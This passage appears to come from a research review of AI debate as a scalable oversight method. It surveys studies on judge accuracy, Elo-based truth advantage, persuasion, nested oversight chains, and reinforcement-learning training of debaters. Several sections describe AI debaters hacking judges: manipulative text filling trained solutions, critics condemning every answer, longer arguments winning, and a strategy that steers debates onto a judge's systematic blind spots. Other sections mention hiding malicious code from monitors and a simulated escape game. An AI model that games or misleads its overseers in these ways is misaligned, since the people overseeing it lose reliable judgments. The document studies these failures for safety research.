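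Correlation among judges could be an even greater problem in a debate, because they all read the same transcript. If a misleading argument exploits a weakness that all copies of a model share, it will win most of their votes. For the same reason, a novice learns little from a second expert who always agrees with the first.

### Can confidence pick out the reliable verdicts?

If judges know when they are likely to be wrong, a principal can act on their confident verdicts and use another method for the rest. In the experiment on scientific topics, people's verdicts after a debate were right 61.3% of the time in the combined sample used for this test. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75.0% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. The rest were right about 56% of the time. Confidence therefore helped predict which verdicts were right, but a quarter of the confident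 ones were still wrong, and the principal would have needed another method for almost three-quarters of the cases.

How much a judge's confidence tells us about accuracy also depends on how the judge became confident. In the same experiment, consultancy raised average confidence to 73 and discussion raised it to 71, but neither made people more accurate. A confidence threshold that works for people who have just read a debate may let through many more errors after consultancy or discussion.

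Rahman and colleagues found a similar difference using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so even after debates they did only slightly better than always saying 50%. They were especially overconfident when they reported more than 80%, the range that a filter would keep.

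Keeping only an AI judge's most confident verdicts can select the wrong ones. This risk can be measured by the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help to tell them apart. After debates, this probability was between 0.83 and 0.89 for AI panel members assigned the true general belief, but between 0.10 and 0.37 for those assigned the false one. Agreeing with the assigned belief added about ten points to a verdict's confidence, while being right added only 3.5. Keeping the most confident verdicts of the misinformed judges would therefore have removed most of the right ones. Gemma's average confidence stayed above 93 in every condition, even where its accuracy fell sharply.

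Agreement between judges is another possible filter. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items in the first dataset, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right, compared with 72.0% of the panel's verdicts overall. Unanimity helped, but nine judges of the same ability whose errors were independent would almost never have been unanimously wrong. A principal who treated unanimous verdicts as almost certainly right would have accepted 29 wrong ones. To find out how many errors a filter misses, the principal needs test questions with known answers, including some on which the judges start out wrong.

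## What happens as debaters outpace the judge?

A judge's measured error rate applies only to the debaters that the judge heard. AI models improve much faster than people do, so a principal also needs to know how the error rate changes as the debaters get better.

When copies of a newer model argue both sides, both debaters improve while the judge stays the same. The judge's accuracy then depends on whether the added skill helps the debater defending the true answer more than the one defending the false answer. One debater may also become stronger than the other, for example when a developer doesn't trust its newest model and uses an older one to criticise it. The stronger debater may then win whichever side it argues.

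### The truth advantage as a rating

Chess players use Elo ratings to compare their skill, and researchers have borrowed them for debaters. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* gives each debater one Elo rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. The first rating minus the second is the debater's truth advantage. When two copies of a model debate each other, they are equally skilled, so the judge's accuracy depends only on this advantage and can be calculated with the Elo formula.

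| Lead of the true side | Judge's accuracy | Truth advantage as a difference in win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0 points |
| 100 points | 64% | 28 points |
| 200 points | 76% | 52 points |
| 400 points | 91% | 82 points |

The same arithmetic implies that the judge becomes less accurate on average as one debater outgrows the other. Suppose that arguing the true side is worth 200 points to any debater. If the dishonest debater is 200 points more skilled, the judge is right half the time. If the dishonest debater is 400 points more skilled, the judge is right only 24% of the time. If the honest debater has that 400-point lead instead, the judge is right 97% of the time. With sides assigned at random, average accuracy is therefore about 60%, compared with 76% for equally skilled debaters. As the difference in skill grows further, accuracy approaches 50%, because the verdict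 depends increasingly on which debater is more skilled rather than which side is true.

A developer can measure debaters' overall skill without knowing the right answers, by counting how often each one wins, but measuring the truth advantage requires an answer key. Without one, a developer could see its debaters becoming more persuasive and not know whether the truth advantage was growing too.

### Better debaters, more accurate judges

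In early 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. The debates were about QuALITY stories that the judges had not read. The researchers made 20 debaters of different strengths from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3.

They varied persuasiveness mainly through best-of-$N$ sampling. In each round, a debater wrote $N$ drafts of its argument. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, read each draft next to a dummy reply in which the opponent merely claimed to be right. The draft it was most likely to vote for went into the debate. Some debaters also revised their arguments after another model criticised them, but this helped less than choosing among drafts. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains levelled off at about 16 drafts.

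The debaters then played a tournament in which each met four opponents and argued both sides of 291 questions. The researchers calculated the ratings from the results. They measured accuracy separately, by having each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions.

Debaters had higher ratings when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Judge accuracy therefore rose with persuasiveness. The trend was the same with GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although only GPT-4-Turbo had helped to choose the drafts. The accuracies below are for a strong debater, GPT-4-Turbo using 16 drafts.

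| Judge | No argument | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

By the Elo formula, 76% corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 points and 88% to about 350.

People also judged debates by two weaker models, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 rated −60. They were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, which was rated 141. Their accuracy was nearly the same with both weaker models, although those two are 139 points apart and Claude is only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. These ratings came from AI judges, so they may not measure what persuades people. The human evidence therefore supports higher accuracy with strong debaters than with weak ones, but not a steady rise with rating.

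#### Why consultancy went the other way

The same selection of drafts made judges less accurate in consultancy, because it helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Part of this decline follows from the arithmetic. Suppose consultants argue for right and wrong answers equally often, and the judge believes them a fraction $w$ of the time, where $w$ is at least one half. Even a judge who believes every true claim must then believe a fraction $2w-1$ of the false ones, so accuracy can't exceed

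$$1.5-w.$$

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael notes that the AI judge believed consultants about 90% of the time. Its accuracy therefore couldn't have been above about 60%, and more persuasive consultants would push this limit towards 50%. Debate has no such limit, because one side always wins and the other loses. Michael reports that debate's upward trend also held in a follow-up study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which used a better-calibrated judge.

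### Where the advantage came from

Better debaters quoted longer passages that the software could verify, while weaker ones more often repeated quotations or made them up. The researchers also examined every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. The honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of these debates and had not answered its opponent properly in 26%. The judge had missed or misread something in 25%.

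So the honest side still had room to improve, which helps explain why stronger debaters made judges more accurate. It also suggests the improvement would slow. Once an honest debater always finds the best passage in a story, more skill can't help it find a better one, but the dishonest debater may still find better ways to explain that passage away.

Selecting among drafts also put fairly mild pressure on the judge. Picking the best of 16 drafts can favour a persuasive trick that the model already uses now and then, but it doesn't teach the model to use the trick every time. The judges did have weaknesses to exploit, since longer arguments earned higher ratings when the researchers told the same models to write 100, 200 or 300 words. The researchers then enforced strict word limits so debaters couldn't win by writing more. The rise in accuracy therefore partly reflects those limits.

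Finally, developers had trained the debaters to be honest, and those assigned a wrong answer often conceded. The researchers rewrote the debaters' instructions to make this rarer. If the models were more willing to lie, arguing for the correct answer might give them less of an advantage.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A debater may argue better for what it believes than for what is true. Models usually believe the right answers to test questions, so most experiments can't separate the two. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models 300 questions, each several times in different wordings, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

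All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, judges should do well when debaters know the truth, but a misconception the debaters share would give the false side the advantage.

The judge's own opinions may also explain the result. When both models spoke simultaneously, an average of 84.5% of the verdicts on a given question went the same way, whichever models were arguing. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shares most of the debaters' moral views, a model arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for the judge's. Carro and colleagues didn't measure the judge's beliefs, so the experiment can't rule this out.

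Carro and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief. It generally preferred the arguments against the debater's belief, especially for clarity and relevance. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. A judge who rewards polish could therefore favour a debater that doesn't believe what it is saying. They point out that lying takes people less effort with practice, but leave open whether their findings would hold for much more capable AI.

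Two other results show how debaters might exploit a judge. When the researchers told a model that the judge held views conflicting with its own, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. When debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference between taking turns and speaking simultaneously, so the advantage of speaking second seems to depend on the judge or the questions.

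### Varying both the debaters and the judge

A judge may also improve over time, especially if it is an AI model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used four games to vary the strength of both the overseer, which they call the Guard, and the system it oversees, which they call the Houdini. In the debate game, the Guard is the judge and the Houdini is the two debaters together. The Guard wins if it picks the right answer.

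Each model has a general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It also has a rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues expect this task rating to be flat for models too weak to play the game at all, then rise with general ability, and finally flatten when the model has nothing left to learn. If $g$ is the general rating, the task rating is

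$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2.\end{cases}$$

The slope $\alpha$ is the number of points a model gains at the task for each point of general ability. The curve can flatten at the top, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw, however clever they are otherwise.

The researchers tested 13 models as both debaters and judges, using 20 questions from each of four sets. On TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit popular falsehoods, models with greater general ability were better judges but not better debaters. Results were similar on two of the other sets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, performance in both roles stayed mostly flat as general ability increased.

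A flat curve for debaters means that making both of them stronger neither helped nor hurt the judge. Engels and colleagues find this encouraging, since it suggests that a good overseer may remain effective against very persuasive systems. But it is a weaker result than the rise in accuracy reported in 2024, because a flat curve with a fixed human judge would mean that better debaters bring no improvement. In Kenton and colleagues' results, accuracy rose as debaters got stronger, but more modestly than in the 2024 experiment. Each set also had only twenty questions, which is very few. Testing many pairs of models on the same questions makes the ratings more stable, but it can't show whether other questions would produce the same curve.

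In the other games, general ability didn't always help overseers more than their opponents. In Mafia, where villagers try to identify a hidden killer, models improved faster at detecting the killer than at playing one. When the task was to hide malicious behaviour in a program, general ability helped the attackers more. But stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their programs worked. Those working programs were no more likely to escape detection than the ones weaker models wrote.

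### Chains of overseers

If a judge is too weak to oversee a very strong system directly, it might oversee a system slightly stronger than itself, which could then oversee a stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. In their model, every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the capability gap at each one but creates more chances to fail.

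Suppose task ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, and an overseer's task rating is 200 points higher than that of an opponent with equal general ability. The final system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Links | Chance of success at each link | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

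Two links are best here, but they raise the chance of success by only three percentage points. Chains work much better when the overseer has a large lead. If the lead and the total gap are both 1,000 points, a single step succeeds half the time and a chain of six about 95% of the time. But a 1,000-point lead means the overseer wins 99.7% of games against an equally capable opponent. The human judges who were right 88% of the time had the equivalent of about a 350-point lead.

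For a gap of 400 Elo points in general capability, Engels and colleagues estimate that the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in detecting malicious code and 9.4% in a simulated AI escape attempt. Debate's rate is higher largely because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. A 51.7% success rate corresponds to a truth advantage of only about 12 Elo points.

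The estimate also goes beyond the data. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap was 274 points. With a 400-point gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. That is a large difference between chatbots, but we can infer little from it about a system that outperforms every human expert.

The result for debate also depends on whether the debaters' fitted curve is exactly flat or slightly sloped. If it were exactly flat, the first judge would have the same chance against every debater, so adding links could only make failure more likely, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single link would be best. Yet they report that in debate the best number of links grows with the gap, so their calculation must rely on the curve having some slope, which they describe as near zero.

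Winning one game at each link is also only a rough proxy for training a trustworthy system. Training uses many verdicts, so random errors may average out and a chain could do better than the product suggests. But mistakes could carry over from one link to the next, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. If the first judge fails to notice that a model has learned to mislead it, the next link starts with an untrustworthy overseer.

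### Persuasion without an opponent

Some AI systems already persuade people better than human experts do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI system or a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could earn bonuses.

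People who talked to the elite debaters moved 8.3 points further towards the assigned position than people who chatted about something unrelated to politics. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters, even though they could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

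Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half to write. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI systems' lead over people was also somewhat larger when the audience knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 when they knew more).

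Each participant in these conversations heard from one persuader, with nobody to challenge it, and the positions had no right answer. The experiment is therefore not a debate and is closer to consultancy with assigned sides. It measures how far an AI system can shift someone's opinion, but not whether an opposing system would shift it back or whether the person ends up closer to the truth.

The experiment is more informative about what could happen if one debater becomes more capable than the other. A human expert arguing against an AI system in text would probably be at a disadvantage, even with the better case, unless the rules limited how much the AI system could write. Debate between two equally capable AI systems avoids this mismatch. But a judge may find it harder to check either side when both write long, dense arguments, and the experiment doesn't test that.

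### Will accuracy rise, peak or fall?

Accuracy may keep rising as debaters improve, peak when they are moderately stronger than the judge, or fall to chance. Which happens depends on how the gap between the ratings of the true and false sides changes. Suppose weak debaters are rated 50 on the true side and 0 on the false side, so the judge is right 57% of the time. Better debaters find much better evidence for the truth, so the ratings become 250 and 50 and accuracy rises to 76%. Still better debaters find little more evidence but lie much better, so the ratings become 300 and 250 and accuracy falls back to 57%.

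#### The case for a continued rise

The 2024 experiment provides the clearest evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters get stronger. Three AI judges showed this trend, and human judges also did better with the strongest debater than with the two weaker ones. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller rise on a wider range of tasks, including with a weaker judge.

These results cover a limited range of debaters, all from 2024 or earlier. On questions about a story, the judge's accuracy should also level off near that of a reader who has the whole story, which was 92.5% for GPT-4-Turbo.

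#### The case for a peak

Debate may help most when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, but the evidence for this is more indirect. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped little or not at all when the judge was as capable as the debaters, and it did not help some weaker judges either.

But these experiments changed the judge, so they don't show that giving the same judge better debaters would make it less accurate. A very weak judge may do badly simply because it is weak. The experiments also measure how much the judge gains from debate, which can peak even if accuracy doesn't. A judge as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, but its verdicts may still be the most accurate. To find out whether accuracy peaks, researchers would need to keep the judge and questions the same and test debaters across a much wider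 range of ability.

#### The case for a fall to chance

The theoretical reasons to expect the judge's accuracy to fall are stronger than the experimental ones. Very advanced debaters may make arguments that the judge can't check at all, or obfuscated arguments whose flaws the honest debater can't locate. In either case, a judge choosing between two equally likely answers can do little better than guess. If the judge has a misconception that favours the wrong answer, accuracy on such questions could fall below 50%.

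Two experimental results point in this direction, but neither shows a judge becoming less accurate because its debaters got stronger. In the 2024 study, the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, fell significantly when debates went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. Those debates became longer, but the debaters stayed the same. Engels and colleagues' estimate of 51.7% is close to chance, but it comes from extending fitted curves beyond the models they tested.

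The three predictions could each be right for different questions. If a short piece of evidence settles the question and the judge can check it, better debaters should find that evidence more often, and the dishonest side can do little to counter it. If the answer depends on a long argument that the judge can't check in parts, greater skill may help both sides equally or help the dishonest side more. The existing upward trend comes largely from questions with short, checkable evidence, so it gives little reason to expect the same trend in debates about research or complex software.

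### Beyond every expert

None of these experiments pairs a human judge with debaters far more capable than any human expert. In the 2024 study, the debaters' main advantage over the judge was access to a story, and a person who read it could do at least as well. Hackenburg and colleagues tested systems that persuade better than elite debaters, but a system can be more persuasive than experts without knowing more than they do.

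The main obstacle is scoring the judge's verdicts, because there is no answer key for questions that experts can't answer. Researchers instead use sandwiching, which tests non-experts on questions that experts can answer. If debate raises non-experts to expert level, Michael considers this evidence that it could also raise experts above their own level.

That inference assumes that the gap between a layperson and an expert resembles the gap between an expert and a much more capable AI system. Human experts share many concepts with laypeople and have practice explaining their work to them. An AI system might rely on a concept that no person has learned, and its opponent would have to explain both the concept and the mistake in the argument.

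Researchers could check the answers to some questions that they couldn't answer themselves. A computer can verify a formal proof that no mathematician could have found, and researchers can check a forecast once the outcome is known. They could withhold the answer from a human judge while two very capable systems debate the question. They would need systems that argue as well as they can for the wrong answer, and debaters at several levels of capability to see how the judge's accuracy changes. They would also have to assume that the judge does equally well on questions that can't be checked this way, where a principal most needs debate.

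## What happens when debaters are trained to win?

In most experiments so far, researchers took models trained for other purposes and told them to argue. The 2018 proposal also trains the debaters through reinforcement learning, using the judge's verdicts as rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training algorithm adjusts it to make attempts with higher rewards more likely. The algorithm has no information about why an attempt won, so it rewards a sound argument and a trick that fools the judge equally.

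This makes training a harder test than prompting. Suppose a debater uses a certain trick in one argument in 1,000. The trick always wins, while the debater's other arguments win half the time. If the debater writes 16 drafts and submits the best one, the trick will appear in the drafts less than 2% of the time. But if each round of training makes every kind of argument more or less common in proportion to how often it wins, the odds of the trick double each round, and after ten rounds it makes up about half of the debater's arguments. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they can also make a rare behaviour common.

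### A judge who looks 99% accurate

A judge's average accuracy is a poor predictor of its accuracy against a debater who is looking for its mistakes. Suppose a recursive debate can end at any of 1,024 elementary questions and the judge always gets the same ten wrong. A test on all 1,024 would show that the judge is 99% accurate.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false total for 1,024 numbers. At each split, she can give the true total for one half and put the whole error in the half that contains one of the judge's ten bad questions. Even if Bob finds and challenges the false figure every time, after ten splits the debate reaches a question that the judge gets wrong. Alice can win every debate this way, and she needs only one bad question to do it. A dishonest Bob could do the same to an honest Alice by challenging true figures until he reached a question on which the judge rejects the truth.

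A judge with a random 1% chance of error on every question would score about the same on a test, but Alice would fool it only about 1% of the time.

Alice doesn't have to know the judge's weak spots in advance. If she places her errors at random, the chance that at least one hits a weak spot is about 63% after 100 debates and over 99% after 500. Training then reinforces the errors that worked. This helps her with new topics only if the weak spots have something in common, such as a type of question that the judge always gets wrong.

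AI judges seem to have weaknesses of this kind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared a model that learned mathematics from true answers with one that learned from a judge's verdicts. The gap between rewards on training problems and lower rewards on new problems was much larger for the model that learned from true answers. The researchers suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be similar across all questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question.

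A protocol could in principle tolerate some systematic mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes a version of debate in which Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to errors on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the queries. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, an argument that fails only when a tenth of its steps are wrong would qualify, but no argument for the total of 1,024 numbers would, because a mistake about any one number changes the total.

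This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving is less sure what happens without it. He also asks which distribution of questions to use when measuring the judge's errors. A judge may err on 1% of the questions that come up in ordinary debates, but training can steer debates towards those questions until they make up much more than 1% of the total.

### Training without assigned sides

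In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear case in which training debaters made a judge more accurate. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. They had the model write two speeches for the same side, then trained it to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training never used the right answers. Training a consultant to persuade the judge didn't produce a similar improvement.

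The experimenters assigned the sides, so they couldn't test whether training makes a model more likely to choose the right one. Verified quotations also limited how much a dishonest debater could mislead the judge. More recent experiments remove both the assigned sides and the verified quotations. A proposer writes its own answer, a critic attacks it, and the researchers measure how often the proposer is right. If the trained system will later answer questions without a debate, this accuracy matters more than the judge's.

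#### Imitating training by choosing among samples

Training runs are expensive, and it can be hard to tell which part of a debate affected the result. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by choosing among many samples. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debaters and a weaker open model as the judge. For each exchange, the judge gave the probability that the proposer should win.

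The researchers then calculated what would happen if a debater drew $n$ of its samples at random and used the best one. In a pool of $N$ solutions, the one with the $r$-th lowest score gets picked with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With $N=50$ and $n=10$, one of the judge's five favorite solutions is picked 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. The critic's ranking is reversed, so the critique that hurts the proposer most comes first. The calculation first finds how well each solution holds up against the critic's choice of critique, then uses those results to model the proposer's choice of solution.

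On programming problems, a proposer that chose its solutions to please the judge won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, choosing solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On formal proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy. Giving the proposer an equivalent amount of extra thinking helped less than debate on programming and puzzles, so the benefits there did not come only from more computation. On the proofs, extra thinking helped more than debate.

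Choosing the most damaging critiques over ordinary ones had no measurable effect on the proposer's accuracy. This is a problem for the case for debate, which relies on the critic improving along with the proposer. But the main experiment covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier the more heavily the researchers optimised the critic, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The debaters also could not reason privately, so critics often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them.

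Gould and colleagues also point out that a better critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary critic. Choosing among ten samples doesn't let a proposer learn from one question how to fool the judge on the next.

### A better proposer and a worse judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters judged whether each solution was correct. It read a solution and a critique and, in longer debates, also the proposer's rebuttal and the critic's final reply.

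The researchers compared these debates with two ways of training the proposer alone. One rewarded it for matching the true answers. The other, a form of open consultancy, rewarded it according to the judge's verdict on its solution, with no critic. The proposer became more accurate in every case. With the Llama judge, debate worked better than consultancy but not as well as training on the true answers. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' original model, the methods worked about equally well. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start, so a critic could not help it much.

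Meanwhile, the Llama judge's own accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps of the longer debates. It rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly whether or not it had found a mistake. The stronger judge's accuracy also fell, but less sharply.

The proposer probably kept improving under such a judge because the training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose half of the attempts are right, and the judge accepts 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.125, and right solutions receive on average 0.075 more than that, while wrong ones receive 0.075 less. Training favours right solutions as long as their average reward is higher, although the signal gets weaker as the difference shrinks. Such a judge can therefore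 still be useful for training, but it would be nearly useless to a principal deciding whether to accept a solution, because it would reject four out of five correct ones.

Wells and colleagues blame the debate's rules. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, has no separate reason to be honest, and always speaks last. They also call their results preliminary. The accuracy curves come from a single random seed, and they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for consultancy.

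### Google DeepMind's experiment

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the rewards. Developers would most like to use such judges on tasks that have no answer key. Google DeepMind's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives the example of a coding agent, which should write maintainable code, not just code that passes tests. The paper's experiment used mathematics instead, so that the researchers could see when the judge was wrong.

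The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which they did not train. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students, and the researchers held half of them back for testing. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

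In the one-player baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate, Bob read the solution and wrote a short critique, and the judge read both before deciding. The same model played Alice and Bob, and each could reason privately before writing. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and each player's reward was the fraction of votes it received. The researchers subtracted a penalty if Bob exceeded a word limit. For comparison, they also trained the model on the true answers.

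| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems | Judge's correlation with the truth during training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, one player | 72.6% | Falls steadily |
| Judge, debate | 74.7% | Stays stable for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | No judge |

Debate improved on the one-player baseline by a modest two points, closing about 45% of the gap between that baseline and training on the true answers. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison is also uncertain because they had only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers.

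The judge's stability, measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, matters more. Without Bob, the judge's rewards kept rising while Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell. At 30% of the way through training, one kind of manipulative text appeared in about 90% of her solutions, and by 60% of the way through it appeared in almost all. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, this manipulation did not become common, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

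The researchers needed the true answers to find each method's peak. A developer without them would not know when to stop one-player training and could easily train past the peak, which would make debate's practical advantage larger than two points. But debate also took longer to peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice and partly because the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

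#### Incentives against instructions

The researchers originally told Bob to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely did by the end, because agreeing with Alice brought him no reward. In other runs, they told him to give the strongest evidence against the solution, and he ended up behaving the same way.

Incentives could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower but eventually reached about the same peak as usual. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than misleading the judge. This is a mild test because Alice only had to ignore an instruction. A model that had acquired its own goal in earlier training might behave differently.

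Bob mostly learned to point out real gaps in Alice's reasoning. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, but this seldom won him a majority of votes. Even when Bob points out a real flaw, the judge may not change its verdict. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Bob using the true answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded him for reaching the right verdict himself, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach it. They don't know whether the judge changed its verdict too rarely or its votes were too noisy for Bob to learn much from them.

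#### Word limits

The result depends on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early experiments without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost all the problems, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the judge stable, although Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated at 150.

They conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of training models to debate unless the rules restrict the players. This agrees with what Wells and colleagues found. But the critic also had the last word in Google DeepMind's main experiment, so having the last word is not enough to make a judge fail. The two studies also used different judges and critique lengths, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time to see which mattered most.

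A word limit stops Bob from overwhelming the judge, but it may also keep him from making a real error clear. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, especially to a judge who doesn't know the subject.

Two other attempts to help the judge failed. Asking it to choose the better of two solutions sped up judge hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her accuracy. Critics that did not learn during training were also no better than no critic. That seems to conflict with Gould and colleagues' finding that an ordinary critic works as well as an optimised one. The results probably differ because Alice has time to adapt to a fixed critic during a long training run, while choosing among ten solutions gives her little opportunity to adapt.

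#### A weaker judge and an extra round

To see what happens when the judge depends more on the debaters, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge much easier to exploit, especially without a critic. Adding a critic helped, and letting Alice reply to Bob helped more. With this extra round, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been in the shorter debate with the normal judge. The normal judge did not benefit from the extra round, presumably because its verdicts were already stable.

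The debates disappointed the researchers because Bob often made false claims about Alice's work and she responded with more forceful language. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details when it had her reply. Her reply may therefore have helped mainly by identifying which of Bob's claims to doubt, but the experiment doesn't show this directly.

### A worse judge or a wider gap?

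*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* says that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. Weakening the judge both makes it less accurate and widens the capability gap, so the paper's experiment can't show which of the two makes hacking worse. If the gap is the cause, a judge that works today will fail as debaters improve, even if its abilities stay the same.

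Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two in a setup with no critic. He trained small models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on grade-school maths problems against several frozen judges. The results below are for the smaller model and three judges from the same Qwen2.5 family, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge's size | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are right |
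|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

None of the judges made the model clearly more accurate, but the weaker ones accepted far more of its wrong answers. The largest judge accepted one solution that was correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had already challenged the assumption that a model can reliably judge whether an answer is right without a reference answer.

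The judge's rewards don't explain all of Wang's results. The smaller model showed no clear improvement in 150 steps even when trained on the true answers. The larger model gained about five points from training on the true answers, so its lack of improvement under a judge is stronger evidence of a problem with the judge's rewards.

To test whether the gap between judge and model determines how quickly a judge fails, Wang compared a 3-billion-parameter judge supervising the smaller model with a 7-billion-parameter judge supervising the larger one. The 3-billion judge had the bigger lead over the model in training but was worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It was fooled 3.5 times sooner than the 7-billion judge, though it should have lasted at least as long if the gap were decisive. Wang counted a judge as fooled once the share of wrong answers it accepted had risen halfway from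 its starting level to 100%.

Across 12 combinations of judge and model, judges that were better at telling correct from incorrect at the start tended to be fooled less by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69). But 12 combinations were too few to rule out the gap between judge and model as an explanation, and in 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the model it supervised. The experiment gives developers a reason to improve the judge, but it can't show that a good judge would withstand debaters far more capable than it is.

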